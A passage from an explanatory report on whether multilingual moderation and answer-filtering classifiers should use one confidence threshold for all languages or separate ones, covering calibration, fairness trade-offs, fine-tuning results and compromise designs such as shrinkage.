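The first 2,000 Tamil examples helped Qwen3.8 a lot, and the next 6,000 helped much less. The loss on Swahili followed the same pattern, falling from 11.9 points to 9.2 and then 8.7. Gemma 4 started with a small loss and gained nothing from Tamil data. No mixture brought Qwen3.8's loss close to Gemma 4's starting loss, so a team that serves Tamil speakers would do better to choose a stronger base model than to collect thousands of examples for a weak one.

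The choice of tasks for the Tamil examples made little difference. Qwen3.8's loss was about the same whether the 4,000 examples were about users' intents and the topics of texts or about inference and causation.

A model could learn a new task from English examples and then do it in Tamil. Adding English maths problems and examples of when to call a tool raised Qwen3.8's Tamil accuracy from 56% to 84% on maths and from 71% to 91% on tool calls. But adding English search examples lowered its accuracy at judging search results in Tamil from 94% to 67%. A team that checked only English would have missed this drop, because the model's English accuracy changed by no more than 3 points.

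For toxicity, English training data didn't improve accuracy in English or Tamil. Tamil accuracy was 53% without it and 50% with it. This is weak evidence about whether skill at detecting toxicity carries over between languages, because there was no improvement in English to carry over. The test's labels may be why accuracy didn't improve, since the published decision models' outputs often didn't match them even in English.

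Other changes to the training didn't close the gap. Updating all of a model's weights worked no better than training a small set of added ones, and at higher learning rates it worked much worse. Twelve times as much data cut Qwen3.5's Tamil loss only from 12.5 to 9.6 points. Two published decision models built on Qwen3.5 lose 4.6 points in Tamil, so their developers did something that wasn't tried in these experiments, but they haven't disclosed their training data.

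Multilingual training improved calibration. Before training, Gemma 4 was almost equally confident in every language but less accurate outside English, so its over-confidence was 3.0 points higher there. After training on English and 13 other languages, the difference was 1.1 points. That helps a shared threshold, but it doesn't make up for lower accuracy.

### A classifier trained on all 51 languages

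Yao and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-RoBERTa, an older and much smaller encoder, that had already been fine-tuned on voice-assistant requests in all 51 test languages. At a threshold of 0.9, it accepted correct English answers only 1.8 percentage points more often than the same answers in other languages. The gap for the commercial interfaces was 8.6 to 11.7 points.

The gap was small partly because the classifier accepted almost everything. It accepted 91% of English requests, including 96% of those it got right, which left little room for a larger English advantage. Accepting so many requests also led to more errors. In Khmer, 13.9% of its accepted answers were wrong, while the highest error rate on any of the commercial interfaces was 8.2%.

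The classifier's expected calibration error ranged only from 9.4% to 14.0% across 51 languages. If the classifier is over-confident by a similar amount in every language, a single higher threshold might reduce errors in all of them. Yao and colleagues didn't test this. A higher threshold would also reject more correct answers, and the gap between English and the other languages could return.

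## What are the arguments for one shared threshold and for separate ones?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the threshold applies to uncorrected scores or to calibrated probabilities. If every score is an accurate probability of harm, a shared threshold applies the same standard to all texts and keeps the total damage from errors as low as possible. Outside English, uncorrected scores are often not accurate probabilities, and a shared threshold then applies different standards to different languages. A team can address both arguments by recalibrating the scores in each language and blocking texts above the same probability everywhere. Even then, speakers of one language may have more harmless posts blocked, or see more harmful ones, than speakers of another.

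### The case for a single standard

Suppose a platform blocks texts with at least a 10% chance of being harmful in one language and at least a 40% chance in another. If it publishes 100 texts from just above the first threshold, about 90 will be harmless and 10 harmful. If it then blocks 100 texts from just below the second threshold, about 40 will be harmful and 60 harmless. The platform blocks as many texts as before, but catches about 30 more harmful ones and wrongly blocks about 30 fewer harmless ones. It can keep making such swaps until the two thresholds meet.

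Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make a similar argument about bail and lending. If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one, whatever group the defendant belongs to. Where both the crimes and the detentions mostly affect the defendant's own community, the same threshold is also best for each community on its own. Moderation is often similar, because a language's speakers both write and read most of the posts in it.

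The argument for a shared threshold assumes that each kind of error does the same harm to everyone, which may be false. Failing to catch a call to violence can do more harm during a war, which is one possible defence of Meta's lower thresholds in the Palestinian territories. Wrongly blocking a post may do more harm in a language whose speakers have few other places to publish. In such cases, different thresholds can be right even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

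The argument also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel don't defend a shared threshold for inaccurate scores. Their example is COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A shared cut-off at 7 would therefore be stricter towards women. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour tools that take gender into account, as Wisconsin's do. By the same reasoning, a team that knows its classifier scores German texts too high should give German a higher threshold.

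Accurate probabilities also require accurate labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a model trained to predict arrests can overstate the risk of people whom the police arrest more readily. Similarly, if content moderators misread a dialect, as BSR suspected for Palestinian Arabic, recalibrating a classifier on their decisions would make its scores match their mistakes.

A shared threshold also has practical advantages. A platform can state one rule to all its users and doesn't need to identify the language of each text. It also avoids fitting thresholds to small samples, which can be unreliable. About half of the thresholds Yao and colleagues fitted exceeded their 5% error target on new requests. But a shared threshold applies the same rule to everyone only if a given score means the same thing in every language, and platforms rarely publish their thresholds.

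The political argument for a shared threshold is more serious. If each language has its own setting, a government or a nervous company can make moderation stricter for one population without affecting anyone else. A shared threshold makes that harder, but it is weak protection. Meta normally used a threshold of 80% for hiding hostile comments, but it chose 25% for Palestinian areas.

### Equal thresholds with unequal errors

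Even perfectly calibrated scores can give two languages very different error rates. Suppose the made-up classifier from earlier separates harmful and harmless texts equally well in languages A and B, but 10% of texts are harmful in A and 1% in B. The team calibrates the scores in both languages by correcting for prevalence. It considers a miss four times as bad as a wrong block, so it blocks texts with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. The first two columns of figures show the result. The other two show the result when both languages must have the same error rates and the team minimizes total errors, counting each miss as four wrong blocks.

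| Per 10,000 texts in each language | A, shared 20% threshold | B, shared 20% threshold | A, equal error rates | B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm at the threshold | 20% | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 3.8% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Recall | 89% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Precision | 72% | 57% | 80% | 27% |
| Total cost of errors | 783 | 184 | 833 | 295 |

With the shared threshold, someone who posts 1,000 harmless texts would have about 38 blocked in A and 5 in B. If each block adds a strike to the account, harmless users of A collect strikes more than seven times as fast as harmless users of B. Chouldechova (2017) makes the same point about sentencing in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If a high-risk score leads to a harsher penalty, people who don't reoffend receive harsher penalties on average in the group with the higher false positive rate.

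The gap arises because the same uncorrected logit implies a higher probability of harm in a language where harmful text is more common. A text with an uncorrected logit of 2.2 has a 48% chance of being harmful in A and an 8% chance in B, so the platform blocks it in A and publishes it in B. Speakers of A may reasonably object that the platform blocks their harmless posts because of what other people write in their language.

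Equalising the error rates removes that difference, but it increases the harm from errors in both languages, by 17% in total. The platform now publishes texts in A with a 30% chance of being harmful and blocks texts in B with a 5% chance. Nearly three quarters of its blocks in B are mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same pattern in the Broward County data. If the best threshold for detention is a 25% risk of violent crime, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants moves the threshold to 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Some members of the first group are then detained at risks too low to justify it, while the second group's communities bear the harm from releasing people who should be detained.

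The two languages in this example have the same AUROC, so prevalence alone causes the gap. A weaker classifier can also cause a gap. Suppose 5% of texts are harmful in each of two languages, and the harmful mean is 3 standard deviations above the harmless mean in the first language but only 1.5 in the second. A calibrated 20% threshold then gives 84% recall and a 2.2% false positive rate in the first language, compared with 39% and 3.7% in the second. Speakers of the second language get less protection and more wrongful blocks under the same calibrated threshold.

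Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could exploit this weakness of calibration by scoring applicants only by postcode and ignoring their income and credit history. The scores could be calibrated, and the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. A classifier with little information about a language affects its speakers in a similar way, though the cause is neglect rather than intent.

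### What do the impossibility results rule out?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that the conflict in this example is general. They consider three conditions, which for moderation would be:

- The scores are calibrated in each language.
- Harmless texts have the same average score in each language.
- Harmful texts have the same average score in each language.

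All three can hold only if the languages have the same prevalence or the classifier predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let $x$ be the average score of harmless texts and $y$ that of harmful texts. In a calibrated language, the average score of all texts equals the prevalence $\pi$, so

$$\pi y + (1-\pi)x = \pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = (1-y)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If two languages share the same $x$ and $y$ but have different prevalences, this can be true for both only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

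Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a threshold. With $F$ for the false positive rate, $R$ for recall and $P$ for precision, she derives

$$F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot R$$

If two languages have the same precision and recall, the earlier formula for precision implies that their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as their odds of harm. Given Tonneau and colleagues' rates of hateful tweets, the false positive rate would have to be 3.2 times as high in French as in English.

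Despite these results, a team can still have the same false positive rate and recall in two languages if it accepts different precision, as the last two columns of the table show. It can also keep calibrated scores and use separate thresholds to equalise either error rate alone. If prevalence differs only slightly between the languages, the gaps in error rates can be small too.

Neither theorem explains a gap between languages with equal prevalence, or a gap caused by wrong scores in one language. Wrong scores are probably why Perspective would have removed extra German tweets, since the same tweets scored much lower in English translation. Better scores could close such gaps without a trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to abandon when a conflict is real.

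### Setting thresholds to equalise errors

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue for equalising error rates across groups and show how to do it without retraining. They plot each group's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold, then choose the thresholds that give one of these rates the same value in every group. For a platform, equal false positive rates would give harmless texts the same chance of staying up in every language, and equal recall would protect readers equally by catching the same share of harmful texts in each.

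Equalising both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, known as equalised odds, is harder because the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. The better-classified group then has to give up accuracy, and the system may have to make some decisions at random. To do this, it uses two thresholds, blocking every text above the higher one, publishing every text below the lower one, and blocking those in between with a set probability. Performance can be no better than in the worst-served group. If the classifier catches 84% of harmful texts in English but only 31% in another language at the same false positive rate, equalised odds at that rate would mean deliberately missing most of the harmful English texts it now catches.

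Hardt and colleagues estimated the costs with 301,536 American credit scores. Their imaginary lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same chance of repayment at each group's threshold | 100% |
| Same score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Same approval rate among people who repay | 92.8% |
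| Same approval rates among people who repay and among people who default | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate for each group overall | 69.8% |

The most profitable lending rule uses a separate credit score threshold for each racial group, because the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Using one threshold for all groups reduces profit by only 0.7%, which suggests that a given score means nearly the same thing in each group. The meaning of a toxicity score can vary far more between languages, so reusing one threshold could do a platform much more harm.

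Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates partly because they give decision-makers an incentive to predict better. If a lender can't predict repayment well in a small group, a profit-maximising rule makes creditworthy members of that group lose out on loans. Requiring equal approval rates among people who repay shifts the cost of poor prediction to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. The same reasoning applies to a platform that must wrongly block no larger a share of harmless posts in Khmer than in English. A weak Khmer classifier then leaves the platform with more missed harmful posts to deal with, which gives it a reason to pay for a better one.

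Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates are a poor measure of whether a system applies the same standard. A false positive rate averages over all harmless texts, including those far from the threshold, so it depends on how many harmless texts look dangerous. They also show that a system can equalise false positive rates by making worse predictions for one group. In the Broward County data, black defendants had the higher false positive rate even though the model ranked them by risk about as accurately as it ranked white defendants. Making the predictions for black defendants less precise closed the gap, but only once their AUROC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

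A more direct test is to label texts that score just above the threshold. If 20% of them are harmful in each language, the platform applies the same standard to both, even if the false positive rates differ. This test can't show whether the classifier misses most of the harmful texts in one language, so a team would still need to measure recall.

Statistical tests can't fully settle the dispute. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical scores, outcomes and group memberships, so no test based on these alone can tell them apart. In one, the best predictor uses group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only a relevant fact, such as income, that tends to differ between the groups. A team that adds 1 to the logit of every text in a language because harm is more common there has to decide whether this predicts harm accurately or unfairly judges each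 text by others in the same language.

### Closing one gap can widen another

A stricter shared threshold can make results less equal even when it improves the average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, raised the confidence threshold on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy on the answers the models gave rose on all five. On an inference test, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of hair colours in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was most confident when it was wrong.

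One of the five datasets contained 448,000 comments, which Jones and colleagues grouped by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity. A stricter threshold sometimes raised accuracy slightly in the worst group and sometimes lowered it. When they instead trained models to be similarly accurate in every group, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in all the groups.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in coverage across languages, which Jones and colleagues didn't compare. In their smaller test of gpt-6-luna, 9 of 50 languages had clearly lower coverage than English at a threshold of 0.7, and 35 did at 0.95. A cautious operator who raises the threshold for everyone may therefore place a growing share of the extra work and delay on speakers of languages other than English.

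Separate thresholds can widen gaps too. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that when groups have different score distributions, a pooled conformal threshold unavoidably distorts inclusion rates (how often the list of possible labels contains the correct one). They also find a tension between fairness criteria. Separate thresholds equalise inclusion rates by giving harder groups longer lists, which leads to more deferrals, as with Somali news.

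Those longer lists can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. In an experiment where people used such lists to make decisions, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that equalising inclusion rates made the outcomes less fair, probably because longer lists are less helpful. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) therefore prioritises lists of similar length and clusters similar cases regardless of group. Neither experiment shows what would happen with moderators and languages, but a team that equalises error rates should also check waiting times and how often moderators correct the system.

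### Dialects, mixed text and mistaken languages

A per-language threshold works only if the system can determine each text's language. Vangala and Vangala point out that a multilingual service usually needs to do this anyway to send texts to the right reviewers, but that language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages.

Moderate language identification errors reduce the benefit of separate thresholds but don't eliminate it. When all logits in a language are 1 lower than in English, a separate threshold raises the made-up classifier's recall from 50% to 84%. If the system mistakes a tenth of that language's texts for English, recall still rises to 81%. English texts that the system assigns to the other language have a false positive rate of 16%, but if this happens to 1% of English texts, the overall English rate rises from 2.3% to 2.4%.

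The same small error distorts the labelled sample more. If 95% of texts are English and 5% are in the other language, misidentified English texts make up about a sixth of those the system assigns to the other language. A team that fits a threshold on this mixture without checking it could set the threshold too high.

Dialects are harder to handle, because a per-language threshold is still shared by all of a language's dialects. A threshold fitted on pooled Arabic posts could suit the most common dialect and still fail on Palestinian Arabic. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a comparable problem in a model that predicts people's occupations. After they equalised inclusion rates for men and women overall, the rates still differed by as much as 16 points within the same occupation. A separate threshold for each combination of gender and occupation would leave few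 labelled examples per threshold, so they kept one threshold per gender and shifted the scores within occupations, which cut the largest gap to 9 points. A platform could try the same with dialects, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them.

Comments that mix Hindi and English, or are in Hindi but written in Latin letters, were rare in HaloGuard's training data and may fit neither language's threshold. A system that assigns each comment to one language can also produce unstable scores. Suppose a comment has a corrected score of 0.40 as Hindi and 0.10 as English. If the language identifier's confidence in Hindi drops from 55% to 45%, the system treats the comment as English and its score falls to 0.10.

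Averaging the two scores, weighted by the identifier's confidence, avoids that jump:

$$p(x) = \sum_L P(L \mid x)\, p_L(x)$$

Here $p_L(x)$ is the score after the correction for language $L$. In the example, $p(x)$ falls only from 0.265 to 0.235. Averaging the corrected scores makes sense for a comment in one language that the system can't identify with confidence. For a comment that mixes two languages, the average is a guess, and the team should check it on labelled mixed text or treat such text as a separate group.

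If each language has its own threshold, some users may switch to the language with the most lenient one. A shared threshold allows the same workaround in any language where the classifier scores harmful content too low.

### Designs between the two

The simplest compromise is to recalibrate the scores for each language and apply the same probability cutoff to all of them. The platform can then tell users that it blocks texts with at least a 20% chance of being harmful, even though the matching thresholds on the raw scores differ between languages. This also limits political pressure, because a company that wanted stricter treatment for one language would have to change its cutoff openly or falsify the calibration data. However, each language needs its own labelled data, and error rates can still differ between languages after recalibration.

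Teams with few labels can fit one correction for a group of related languages. The evidence for grouping by language family is mixed. Nemecek and colleagues found that differences in watermark detection mostly followed language families, but six of their eight families contained only one language, so even a random grouping would account for about 70% of the differences. For harmful text, Aziz and colleagues found no reliable advantage in using labels from a related language. It may be safer to group languages whose scores behave similarly on a small labelled sample. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) proposes learning the groups from the model's internal representations, which could avoid the need for language labels.

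A team can also arrange groups in a hierarchy, for example dialect, language, language family and all languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on multiple-choice questions grouped by features such as difficulty. The system starts with the most specific group and moves to the next broader one if the group has no certified threshold or its threshold rejects the answer. The answers that reach a broader group are harder than average, so Salem and colleagues calibrate that group's threshold only on answers that the narrower groups didn't accept.

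When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single global threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. The hierarchy never exceeded the limit on one benchmark with two of the three models, but its answer rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than the global threshold's. On a harder benchmark, it sometimes answered no questions.

Applying this design to languages would require many labels. To be 90% confident that all 60 groups meet a 5% error limit, each group needs at least 125 error-free answers, compared with 45 if there were only one group. Salem and colleagues also drop groups with fewer than 30 examples, so a language with almost no labels, such as Oromo, would fall back on the threshold for all languages. This is risky because that threshold failed on Oromo in Vangala and Vangala's test.

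Shrinkage is another way to use a small sample. The team takes a weighted average of a language's own threshold and the shared one:

$$\tau_L^{*} = w\,\tau_L + (1-w)\,\tau_{\text{shared}}, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V + s_L^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the right thresholds across languages, and $s_L$ is the standard error of the threshold fitted for language $L$. The less certain the fitted threshold is, the less weight it gets. Suppose the right thresholds vary between languages with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits around the shared one. The shared threshold then has a typical error of 0.50, whatever the number of labels. The other errors might look like this:

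| Labels in the language | Typical error of its own threshold | Weight on its own threshold | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 56% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.19 |

With 20 labels, the separate threshold is worse than the shared one, and shrinkage is slightly better than either. With 500 labels, shrinkage makes little difference. Which approach is better also depends on how much the languages actually differ. In Du and colleagues' tests, thresholds fitted on only 50 items came closer to the accuracy target on average than the English threshold did.

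Shrinkage reduces the average error across languages, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. Somali needed a much stricter threshold than the pooled one, and shrinkage would move it back towards the pooled value that had failed. If even a small sample suggests that a language needs a very different threshold from the others, the team should collect more labels before relying on the average.
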